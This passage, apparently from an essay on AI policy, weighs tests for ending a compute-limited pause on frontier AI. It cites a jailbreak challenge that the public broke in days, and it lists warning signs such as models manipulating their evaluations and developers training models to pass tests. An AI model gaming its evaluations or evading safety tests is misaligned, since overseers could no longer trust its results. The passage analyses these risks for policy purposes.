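| Progress in safety research and society's preparations | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rating for incidents seems too high. A period without incidents under the limits would show that existing models were fairly safe, but little about the stronger ones developers would build next. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

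A global project would reduce the pressure to race, but its managers would still have to decide when to proceed. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but also the hardest for governments to define. They could ask a council of experts whether ending the pause would noticeably raise the risk of human extinction. But governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently from the council, and refuse to be bound by its answer.

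More specific tests for ending a pause would leave less room for argument. Developers might have to build a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings, or prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements. Nobody knows how to do either for a frontier model. A third test could require a model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful content. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been enough to end a pause, the pause would have ended too early.

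No single test is likely to be enough, and companies with a lot of money at stake would train their models to pass whatever tests governments chose. Finke therefore envisages raising the compute limit in steps instead of removing it at once. Governments could also agree in advance on when to lower it again. Wagman's proposed warning signs for slowing AI development would suit this purpose. They include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and development methods that make it harder for people to see what the models are doing.
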